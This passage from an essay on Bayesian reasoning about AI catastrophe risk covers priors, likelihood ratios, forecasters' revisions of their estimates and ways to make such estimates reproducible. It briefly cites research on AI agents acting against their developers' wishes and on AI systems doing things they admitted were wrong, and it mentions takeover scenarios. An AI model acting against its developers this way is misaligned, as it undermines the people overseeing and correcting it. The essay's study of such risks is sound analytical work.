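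Spiegelhalter and his colleagues paired this with an enthusiastic prior, which is centred on the hoped-for gain and leaves a 5% chance that the treatment does harm. It tests whether disappointing results would convince a believer. If the same trial had found no gain, the enthusiast would still be 82% sure that the drug helps, so the researchers might want more patients before giving up on it.

For a yes-or-no claim like AI catastrophe, a sceptical prior is a low probability. If the analyst's sceptic starts at 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises his probability to 0.3%. She would need a ratio of about 10 to get him to 1%, and 999 to get him to even odds. So the recent incidents shouldn't convince such a sceptic, and she can say so without giving up her own 25%.

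This test can mislead in either direction. An analyst who already knows that her likelihood ratio is 3 can invent a "sceptic" who starts at 25% and report that the evidence brought him to even odds. Almost no evidence will persuade a sceptic who starts at one in a billion, and his continued doubt isn't evidence about whether AI is safe. Medical researchers can reduce these problems by fixing the prior before the trial and recruiting more patients if the result is unclear, but an analyst of AI risk usually knows the evidence already and can't collect more on demand.

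### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how far long, careful argument moves people who disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that followed up the 2022 persuasion tournament. The institute brought together 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people who were worried about AI. It found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

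The participants asked each other to explain their views in an online forum and in about 35 video calls, each an hour long. On the calls, they had to summarise the other side's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

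| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate may not have caused even this much change. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release.

The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments well, and they had similar expectations of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI will lead to at least one of several terrible outcomes,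 such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a similar 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These are different reference classes, so the groups disagreed partly about priors. They also disagreed about what counts as strong evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

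An analyst who wants to persuade a reader who disagrees should consider which evidence to present as well as which prior to start from. The questions most informative to the worried group were mostly about AI safety research, while those most informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers became more or less worried, so a sceptical reader may pay more attention to another sceptic's change of mind than to the analyst's.

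No single piece of evidence is likely to settle the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a sceptic could learn from one of the better questions. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would raise that to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happened by 2030, and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The event would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, slightly higher than that of the analyst's evidence about recent incidents.

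One reader of the results objected that the institute had picked the most sceptical forecasters and the most worried experts, so it was no surprise that they didn't change their minds. The institute did choose people for their disagreement, recruiting sceptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and worried participants whom it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. The starting gap therefore can't show how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

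The two groups may have moved so little towards each other partly because the institute selected people who are unusually hard to persuade on this subject. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried. Selecting people with extreme forecasts doesn't by itself explain the result, because they have plenty of room to move towards the middle. The study is better evidence about committed opponents than about a typical reader who has never thought much about the question.

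Researchers in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on a study with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. One respondent thought scientists' priors were "not relevant for science" and that science should concern only theory and evidence.

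### When "my prior is low" is an answer

The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's review shows why priors are hard to leave out. He lists five things that could prevent disaster, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents
- 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- 70% that more sophisticated methods make them safe if ordinary training doesn't
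- 60% that people see AI attempt something terrible and shut it down in time
- 20% that AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone

Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. He separately puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through people's use of AI at about 8%.

Harms complains that the reviewer calls Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident while knowing almost nothing about the priors and experiences behind their pessimism. He would rather people discuss ideas than whether someone has the right posterior. A commenter replied that he would point to the murder rate if somebody claimed to have a 62% chance of being murdered within a year, even without knowing why they were afraid.

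In the murder case, "my prior is low" is a reasonable answer because the murder rate comes from a great many similar people, and the frightened person can respond by explaining how their situation differs. The commenter added that a dispute over priors can hide a dispute over evidence. Someone who has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, might call 50% their prior, but their real mistake would be giving one death too much weight as evidence.

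Harms answered with his own example, in which Yudkowsky starts at 80% and Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%, and they could reasonably end at 99% and 5% after seeing the same evidence. Both moves imply a likelihood ratio of about 25, so the two men would agree about how strong the evidence is. To come closer together, they would have to discuss why their priors differ rather than discuss that evidence further, and Harms's advice makes it easy to avoid discussing priors. He doesn't entirely follow the advice, since he also says that anyone who gives doom less than a 5% chance if superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed.

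His criticism of the five stages is stronger. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer splits an event into many steps and gives each a moderate probability, so the total is low however likely the event is. Splitting can also make disaster look likely. Harms splits survival into a hundred yearly steps. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds reasonable, but it implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within a century.

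Bentham's Bulldog says he avoids the fallacy because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. But he also defends his total by taking "the outside view on each step", and an expectation that things usually turn out fine should weaken after several safeguards have failed. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI safety is a hard problem, and that ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods each fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Ordinary training then fails 30% of the time overall, as he says. But its failure would suggest that the problem is hard, raising the chance that the other methods also fail from 30% to 70%. That would raise his total from 2.6% to 6%.

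Harms gives a reason to think that the reviewer didn't update enough. The reviewer is optimistic about the more sophisticated methods partly because people can steer AI through reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning is part of the ordinary training that has already failed by the time those methods are used. Appealing to a low prior doesn't answer this argument, which is about what to expect after that failure.

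But the review as a whole engages with the book. It gives reasons at every stage, and readers can change any number they disagree with. Harms's case for pessimism is harder to check where he relies on MIRI's many years looking for solutions and "coming up empty-handed". That experience is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a small group was to fail even if the problem can be solved. If the group had a 95% chance of failing if the problem was unsolvable and an 80% chance if it was solvable, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

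Both sides would also have to explain their starting points. In another forum discussion, a writer began with a very low probability of doom and counted all the weaker arguments for it together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. A commenter asked him to imagine debating someone who starts at 50%. The same bit of evidence moves one person from 1% to about 2% and the other from 50% to about 67%, and neither has given the other a reason to move further.

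## Reporting a change of mind honestly

Starting from a sceptic's prior may help the analyst persuade someone, but it leaves out what she herself believed before weighing the evidence. Readers who rely on her judgement will want to know that too.

Choosing a new prior can hide a change of mind. Suppose that by late 2026 the forecaster no longer trusts the arguments behind her 10% estimate. She chooses a new prior of 1%, applies the likelihood ratio of 3, and publishes 2.9% under the headline that recent incidents have almost tripled the risk. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who never saw the 10% would think she had become more worried, when her estimate has fallen by more than two-thirds. If she started from 10%, she would have to explain why her odds fell to about a quarter of their old level when the evidence should have tripled them.

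Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, openly reports a change of mind in *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*. He writes that he would have been wrong about how AI leads to disaster, because people have now lived for several years with general-purpose AI that can pass for human in conversation. He then sets out to explain how his main scenario has changed.

Readers may not be able to follow a change of mind even when the forecaster publishes the old number. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young (2025) listed reasons for worrying less about AI, including the cost of AI infrastructure, though he admitted he hadn't done the maths on that cost. A commenter couldn't see why the list should take Young's probability of doom from 5% to 1%. That fall divides the odds by about 5, and readers can't tell which items contributed most to it.

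### When the old number wasn't sincere

Using a stated position as the prior is honest only if the analyst believed it. Suppose her actual credence in January 2025 was 20%, but she published 10% to sound moderate. New evidence then raises her credence to 43%. If she publishes 43% next to the old 10%, readers will infer that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of almost 7, when she thinks it was 3.

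People who care about their reputations might misreport what they think. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. Observers see his decisions but not the information behind them. A manager with good information has reason to depart further from what everyone expected, so one who wants to look able exaggerates what he knows. Later he becomes unwilling to respond to news, because a large change of course would suggest that his early information was poor.

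A forecaster might publish an estimate of 40% early on to look perceptive, then defend it for years. But forecasters can also improve their reputation by changing their minds, if observers believe that more able people's information improves faster. In a community that praises people for updating, a forecaster might exaggerate a revision.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model advisers who want to seem well informed. Suppose everyone gives a 5% chance that a certain AI company will have a serious accident this year. An adviser has private information that is right 80% of the time, and it points to an accident. Her estimate rises to 17%, so a warning would still have an 83% chance of turning out wrong. If she cares only about her reputation, she predicts no accident. Readers who understand this learn nothing from her, because she would have said the same whatever she had seen. In the model,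 an adviser can't convey information once the shared view leans strongly enough towards one outcome. When several advisers speak in turn, the later ones can stop being informative before anyone has established the truth.

Unlike the accident forecast, which can be checked by December, a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the forecaster's reputation depends more on what her audience already believes.

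Concern about how others will react could push a forecaster's number either way. A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 report worried that low estimates feel "conservative" to people who fear sounding alarmist about a strange risk. Carlsmith replied that raising a number to be on the safe side is also a mistake, and that he had tried not to adjust his in either direction. A forecaster who wants attention has an incentive to give an extreme number, because if she is right she could get all the credit instead of sharing it with everyone who gave the same estimate.

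These models describe the incentives forecasters face, but not how far any particular forecaster has given in to them. Readers who know about the incentives can try to correct for them, but they may then have to treat a stated number as only a rough category. If "10%" from a professional forecaster means "worried but not despairing", it might cover anything from 5% to 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise 5% to 14% and 20% to 43%, so using exactly 10% as the prior would be falsely precise.

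### From 3.38% to 17.42%

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, which Liam Robins published in August 2026, combines his own estimate of 42.22% with the superforecasters' 0.88%. His all-things-considered estimate had risen to 17.42% from 3.38% a year earlier, but he says that most of the increase came from a change in method. His inside view had risen only from 37.5% to 42.22%, so comparing the two final estimates alone would exaggerate how much the year's events had alarmed him.

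In 2025, Robins had multiplied his inside view by three factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought people would probably be fine
- 0.6, because AI developers and top government officials seemed to think so too

Together they come to 0.09, and 9% of 37.5% is 3.38%. Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. Multiplying the odds by 0.09 would have given a probability of 5.1%.

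We can estimate the effect of the new inside view by applying last year's discount to it. That discount, from 37.5% to 3.38%, divided the odds by about 17. Dividing the odds of the new inside view by 17 gives 4.1%, and multiplying its probability by 0.09, as Robins did, gives 3.8%. Either way, the new inside view accounts for less than one of the 14 percentage points.

The table uses his own method of multiplying probabilities and changes one part of the calculation at a time. He treats last year's factor of 0.2 as an 80% weight on the superforecasters.

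| Change | Estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 3.38% | |
| New inside view | 3.8% | Mostly new evidence |
| No discount for failed predictions of doom | 5.1% | Corrected error |
| No discount for unworried insiders | 8.4% | Corrected error and new evidence |
| 80% weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 9.1% | New survey |
| 60% weight instead of 80% | 17.4% | Judgement and some new evidence |

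The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, but the lower weight on superforecasters and his choice of linear pooling clearly both matter a great deal.

The small change in Robins's inside view also combines larger changes that partly offset each other. He cut the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, citing better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics. He also cut the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%. But he raised the chance that people could stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because companies and governments had reacted to the year's incidents. Applied in that order, these changes move his inside view from 37.5% to 42.0%, then to 46.9%, then back down to 42.2%, so the third cancels about half of the increase from the first two.

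### Which number did he start from?

The Effective Altruism Forum version of last year's estimate gives a different figure. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started from an inside view of 30.63%, which the same three factors reduced to 2.76%. Later that month he read an Anthropic paper on AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, and lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That raised his inside view to 37.5% and his final estimate to 3.38%, which he put in the newsletter version of the post.

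Robins revised his estimate again in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), a conversation with Shapira. After an hour of argument, he softened his three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, raising his estimate to 8%, though he said his gut feeling was still about 5%. Shapira had told him that he considers estimates from 10% to 90% sane and suspects that people who say 4% are being dumb. He also praised Robins for the size of his update. Robins may have found the arguments convincing, but he also had a social reason to raise his estimate.

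So his position in the summer of 2025 could be 2.76%, 3.38%, 5% or 8%. The move to 17.42% raised his odds about sixfold if he started at 3.38%, but only by a factor of 2.4 if he started at 8%. His 2026 post compares the new estimate with 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%.

The old and new estimates also combine forecasts of different events. In 2025 Robins put the chance of doom by 2040 at 2.76%, but his discount for superforecasters relied on a figure of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. That figure came from a group the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited partly for their scepticism. In 2026 he compared his inside view with the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If he had used their 2.4% for 2100, his final estimate would have been 18.3%.

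His own 42.22% covers more than mass death. Multiplying the probabilities for an AI takeover gives about 33%. We get the other 9 points if we also count as doom a fifth of the futures in which AI turns out aligned or harmless. That fifth fits his 80% chance that people "enjoy peace" once they have solved how to align superintelligent AI. With 33% as the inside view, the same weights would give a final estimate of 13.7%. A reader who wants the chance of extinction or mass death by 2100 therefore can't simply take 17.42% as a prior.

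### Three reasons for one revision

Robins is unusually open about his reasoning, so a reader can reconstruct most of his change of mind. But his division of the change into new evidence and a new method is too coarse, because a change of method can itself be a response to evidence. He now trusts the superforecasters less, partly because they had thought an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad very unlikely, and AI reached that standard in July 2025, after he wrote his first post.

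If the weights are the chances that each forecast is right, lowering the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% requires evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. Experts in the same tournament gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who would have agreed with the experts could justify the whole change, but only if skill at forecasting mathematics carried over fully to forecasting extinction. Short-term accuracy is only weakly linked to long-term risk estimates, which suggests a smaller change.

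A more useful report would separate the effects of new evidence, a revised prior, and a corrected error. Carlsmith's account of raising his estimate from 5% to above 10% mixes new evidence with error correction.

To separate new evidence, corrected errors and revised priors, the analyst can ask why the forecaster didn't make each change in January 2025. If the relevant event hadn't happened yet, or she hadn't heard about it, the change reflects new evidence. If she had all the information she needed but reasoned badly, the change corrects an error. If she now prefers a different reference class or gives simple hypotheses more credit, and doesn't think her earlier choice was a mistake, she has revised her prior.

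Suppose she finds that two studies behind her 10% used the same data, so she had counted one of them twice and doubled her odds by mistake. She also decides that her base rate should be 3% instead of 2%. She then adds the new evidence:

| Reason | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published in January 2025 | | 10% |
| Corrected error | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Revised prior | 1.5 | 7.7% |
| New evidence | 3 | 20% |

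If she reported only that she had moved from 10% to 20%, readers would infer a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and underestimate the strength of her new evidence. The factors by which her odds changed are also better to report than the percentage points, because they don't depend on the order in which she counts the evidence. The new evidence triples her odds whether it adds 15 points, when counted first, or 12, when counted last.

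Different readers need different rows. A reader with his own prior should normally update only on the factor of 3, because the other two factors concern how she had reasoned before. A reader who had adopted her 10% also needs the correction. A reader who accepts everything except the new base rate can divide her final odds by 1.5, which gives a probability of 14%.

### Can people remember why they changed their minds?

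The main objection to this kind of report is that people may not know which reason moved them. Hindsight makes the reason harder to identify, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. In January 2025 the analyst gave incidents a 20% chance in safe futures. If she later remembers that as 45%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.3, and the evidence seems to justify a risk estimate of only 13%. She may still feel that 25% is right, conclude that her old risk estimate must have been a mistake, and report that she corrected an error when new evidence had changed her mind.

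It is similarly unclear what changed Robins's mind. In a 2026 post, he put the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness at 15%, lower than before. He attributed the change partly to weak evidence, such as AI systems doing things they admitted were wrong, and partly to a shift in his "vibes" about moral philosophy. But a year earlier, in the interview *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he had said that Shapira could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%. Shapira argued that some people are both intelligent and psychopathic, and that evolution explains human morality without any moral truth for a clever AI to discover. That argument may account for some of the drop to 15%, and the AI incidents may have contributed less than they seem to.

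His discount for insiders raises the opposite problem. In the 2026 post he calls it "incredibly politically naive" to have taken their silence as reassuring, which makes the change sound like a corrected error. But in the 2025 conversation he had said he would make that factor much weaker if people inside the companies began signaling that they were worried. By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow progress in AI. By the standard he set in 2025, some of this change was a response to new evidence.

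It can also be unclear whether a forecaster's explanation came before or after the number. Shapira noticed that the three factors had lowered an inside view of 38% to almost exactly Robins's intuitive estimate of 3%. Robins understood why that looked suspicious, but said his intuition was 3% because he had already been taking those factors into account. A commenter on the 2025 post also suspected that Robins might have chosen other factors if his analysis had produced a different number. Robins can't settle this from memory, because he would expect to remember it the same way whether the explanation or the number came first.

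Memory matters less when the old calculation is still available. Because Robins had published the numbers, anyone could work out that last year's discount would have turned the new inside view into about 4%. That calculation shows which inputs changed and how much they mattered, but not why he changed them. For that, readers still have to rely partly on his own account.

If the analyst's odds have tripled but she can trace only a doubling to particular events, she can report the remaining factor of 1.5 in its own row, marked as unexplained. Readers might give that factor some weight if they think the analyst has noticed something she can't put into words, or they can leave it out if they suspect that her mood has changed.

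## Making the analysis reproducible

Readers must be able to redo the analyst's calculation without the unexplained factor of 1.5, or with any other number changed. This is a modest standard of reproducibility. A stricter standard also requires that another researcher with the same question and evidence would choose the same inputs.

Her published 10% makes the calculation easy to repeat, since anyone can look up the number and its date, multiply the odds by 3 and get 25%. But the 10% came from her own judgement, and another researcher would probably have picked a different number. A rule looks easier to repeat and less dependent on the researcher's judgement, because anyone who applies Laplace's rule to her list of 48 failed prophecies gets 2%.

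The weak point is the choice of rule. A colleague could apply the same formula to the three expert warnings and get 20%. If both then multiply the odds by 16.3 to account for all the AI evidence, old and new, she finishes at 25% and he finishes at 80%. If she had tried both lists and kept the one she liked, her readers couldn't tell. According to *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018), researchers can manipulate Bayesian tests too, because choosing a prior gives them even more discretion.

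Liam Robins's 2025 estimate was reproducible only in the modest sense that anyone can redo his multiplication. Before he started, Robins believed that the risk was between 1% and 5%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he recalls that his inside view "seemed far too high", so he marked it down using three factors. A commenter pointed out that these factors confined the answer to between 0% and 9%, whatever the rest of the analysis produced, and suspected that Robins might have chosen others if his analysis had ended elsewhere. If his inside view had come out at 5%, for example, the same factors would have given 0.45%, and he might have found such a steep discount unreasonable. Readers could have ruled out the commenter's suspicion only if Robins had fixed the factors before he worked out the inside view.

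Many published Bayesian analyses omit information needed to reproduce them. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* cites a review of 17 articles on medical devices, of which only 24% fully reported the prior. In a separate review of 34 articles comparing treatments, about 53% reported the prior and 21% shared their computer code.

### Sealing the prior

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends that researchers preregister their prior odds by putting them on a dated record before running the experiment. This protects them from hindsight and from the temptation to adjust the numbers afterwards. The analyst's record would contain the exact claim and its deadline, the 2%, the list of 48 technologies with her reasons for choosing it, and the evidence cut-off. If she wants to keep the prior secret for now, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would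 almost certainly be different if she later changed the file.

Recording the cut-off matters because forecasters with different evidence aren't comparable. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 entrants. But 275 of them predicted after o3, then a new OpenAI model, appeared, so they could take it into account. He came eighth among the 138 who, like him, predicted before it appeared.

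Sealing a prior doesn't prevent the analyst from trying five in private and sealing her favourite. She also knows what happened in 2025 and 2026, so a prior she seals now may reflect those events. The method works best for evidence that hasn't arrived yet. For example, she could seal 25% in late 2026 as her prior for weighing evidence from 2027.

Sealing could also make her more stubborn. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, raises the worry that researchers who register a plan become invested in it and interpret the results in its favour. Having someone with no reputation at stake choose the prior for her would reduce this risk.

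### One row for each item

Sealing the prior doesn't stop the analyst from counting evidence twice or adjusting its strength. For that she needs a log with a row for each item, its source, its date and the judgements behind its ratio. Suppose the run of incidents in the running example consisted of two:

| Item | Chance in catastrophe futures | Chance in other futures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
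| First incident | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Second incident, given the first | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Both | 60% | 20% | 3 |

She estimates the second ratio "given the first" incident, so she has to state how much the two overlap. A reader who thinks that one careless company caused both, and that the second adds no evidence, can set its ratio to 1. From a prior of 10%, he would finish at 18% instead of 25%.

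Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a log of this kind into a forecasting system that runs on language models. The system first looks for a quantitative model of the question, such as a model of share prices, and uses it to calculate a base probability. It then lists factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each a ratio. A scope check removes factors that the base probability already covers, and an independence check merges or discards factors that share an underlying cause. The system then multiplies the base odds by the remaining ratios to get the forecast.

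With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this system made better forecasts than the same model did when it searched the web and answered freely. Its Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.123 compared with 0.134 for free search on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 0.087 compared with 0.103 on questions from Kalshi. Adding the factors to the base probability improved the forecasts in every setting. But much of the improvement over free search may come from the quantitative models, and nobody has a model of AI catastrophe equivalent to a share-price model.

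A log of search results can also miss a change in the forecast that no new item caused. In one of Murphy's examples, a language model estimated the chance that the website WorldAtlas.com would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Its estimate stayed at 65% through seven steps of searching, then dropped to 28% when it submitted its answer. The model had found nothing new at that point, but had put together two earlier clues that the site used static maps, which someone would have to redraw by hand. The drop was an improvement, since the site didn't adopt the name in time. The analyst needs a separate row for such a change, with a note on which older items it concerns.

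### Judging the evidence without seeing the prior

Logging the ratios doesn't make them impartial. An analyst who wants to stay near 10% may persuade herself that incidents were almost as likely in safe futures as in unsafe ones.

Forensic scientists have the same problem when they know too much about a suspect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

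One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the crime scene evidence before they see anything about the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory emphasized this order more partly because of the Mayfield case. The FBI had wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

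*Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* describes an arrangement in which the forensic scientist reports only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. The analyst could copy this by asking a colleague, who hasn't seen her prior or running total, to estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be in futures with a catastrophe and in futures without one.

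Her colleague may already know that she published 10%, since few people study AI risk, and he has his own opinion. She could ask people from outside the field, but they might misjudge technical evidence. Some forensic examiners similarly object to blinding because they think context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites Bill Thompson's analysis, which found that irrelevant context can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners more willing to declare a match. So the colleague should have the technical background he needs to judge an item, but not the number the analyst hopes to defend.

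He also needs a precise description of both hypotheses, because a likelihood ratio can itself depend on a prior. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves this for a common statistical model. Suppose a study finds an effect two standard errors above zero. A researcher who expects real effects to be about the size of one standard error gets a ratio of 1.9 in favour of a real effect. Another, who expects effects ten times as large, gets 0.7 from the same data, which is evidence against a real effect. The second researcher put most of the probability on large effects, which the study didn't find. The analyst should therefore seal both the prior and her split between catastrophes from misuse and from AI pursuing its own goals.

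Murphy took a similar precaution in his test of explicit Bayesian updating. His system keeps a running summary of the evidence and its current probability. Before asking the language model to rate new search results, he removed the probability from the summary so it couldn't influence the ratings. He also asked about the yes and no answers separately. When he asked for the ratio directly, the model inflated it and often got the direction wrong.

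The table shows how the methods scored on 80 questions. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting probability, with no update | 63.1 |
| Best explicit Bayesian update | 65.7 |
| The model's ordinary update, by judgement | 70.4 |

The explicit update achieved only a little over a third of the improvement that the ordinary one did. Murphy's results suggest that a calculation readers can check line by line may be less accurate than an overall judgement they can't check. They don't establish whether hiding the probability helped, because he didn't compare a hidden probability with a visible one. The analyst could publish both the calculation and the judgement, and list the difference as unexplained.

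### Saying in advance what would change the answer

An analyst can also commit in advance to how she will update on future events. Suppose she thinks a certain kind of incident has a 30% chance of occurring during 2027 if the future holds a catastrophe and a 15% chance if it doesn't. If the incident happens, she doubles her odds of catastrophe, which raises her probability from 25% to 40%. If it doesn't, she multiplies her odds by 0.82 (70% divided by 85%), which lowers her probability to 22%. Publishing both numbers stops her from treating the incident as alarming if it happens but ignoring its absence if it doesn't.

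In 2026 a contributor to an online forum did something similar when grading the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on AGI that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The contributor graded the prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong, because these models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The grade would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row. A commenter replied that open-source models were already far behind, and that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one. Publishing the condition settled which future evidence would count, but people still disagreed about what the prediction meant.

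Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met, and ideally that person gains nothing from the answer. Eli Lifland, who made those decisions and chose the scoring method for the 2025 forecasting contest, kept his name off the leaderboard.

### A table of priors

An analyst who can't persuade readers to accept one prior can show them the results under several. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) encourages researchers to try a range of priors, even after collecting the data, as long as they report each one with its posterior. *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* recommends that researchers fix their original prior first, keep it, and use the others only to check how robust the result is.

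The next table applies this to all the AI evidence, which she thinks multiplies the odds by 16.3. She might be wrong about that too, so the table also shows the results if the evidence is half or twice as strong.

| Prior, before any AI evidence | Odds × 8.2 | Odds × 16.3 | Odds × 32.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 14% | 25% |
| 2% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

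According to *The Bayesian audit*, a claim is unstable if it holds only under a narrow or extreme set of priors. By that standard, the analyst can defend the claim that the risk is above 1%, because it fails in only one of the twelve cells. She can't defend the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, because it holds only for readers who gave catastrophe even odds before hearing anything about AI.

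Her published 10% doesn't belong in this table. It already reflects the AI evidence up to January 2025, so using it as a prior would count that evidence twice. The same goes for any survey of what experts think today. She could also make her result look robust by listing only priors between 1% and 3%, so she should choose the range before she calculates it.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

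Readers who can't settle on a prior may find it easier to reverse the calculation and ask what prior someone would need to reach a given conclusion:

prior odds = posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

For a posterior of 10%, dividing odds of 1 to 9 by 16.3 gives odds of about 1 to 147, or 0.7%. So a reader who accepts the analyst's view of the evidence should end at 10% or more only if he started at about 0.7% or more. Other conclusions have their own thresholds:

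| To end at or above | A reader must have started at or above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 36% |

*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1950 Good considered how to test for extrasensory perception (ESP) when believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior. Suppose a person guesses a series of random digits, and ESP would make every guess correct. Each correct guess is then ten times as probable with ESP as by chance. After three correct guesses in a row, anyone whose prior odds on ESP were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. After 20, a sceptic would need prior odds below 1 in 10^20 to do so. He might then realise that his prior was never that low, perhaps because he would suspect cheating first.

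I. J. Good called this the device of imaginary results, because nobody has to run the experiment. The analyst can use it to find her own prior by imagining evidence just strong enough to bring her to even odds. Her prior is 2% if that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 49, and 0.1% if it would need a ratio of 999.

Some statisticians call the reverse method cheating because it lets people choose whatever prior produces the answer they want. That objection would apply if the analyst adopted 0.7% because it leads to 10%, but she can instead present 0.7% as a threshold and let readers judge, from other knowledge, whether a reasonable prior is above or below it. Base rates could help. Her list of failed prophecies gives 2%, above the threshold, while Rohin Shah's suggestion of 0.1% is below it.

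The threshold applies only to a prior that leaves out all the evidence counted in the factor of 16.3. Suppose a reader has followed AI for years and now puts the risk at 5%. Because 5% is well above the 0.7% threshold, he multiplies his odds by 16.3 and arrives at 46%. But his 5% already reflected most of that evidence. If it reflected all of it, and he accepts the 16.3, his prior without the evidence comes from dividing his odds by 16.3. That prior is about 0.3%, which is below the threshold, and his estimate should stay at 5%.

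Held and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction on medical trials. Seven trials of steroids for hospital patients with COVID-19 gave a combined odds ratio of 0.66, so the treated patients' odds of dying were about two-thirds those of the other patients. Without the largest trial, the odds ratio is 0.77. Researchers can then compare that trial with the other six without including it on both sides of the comparison. This subtraction is exact because each trial has a known result and margin of error, whereas the reader can only guess how much of his 5% came from each thing he has read.

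### Doing without a single probability

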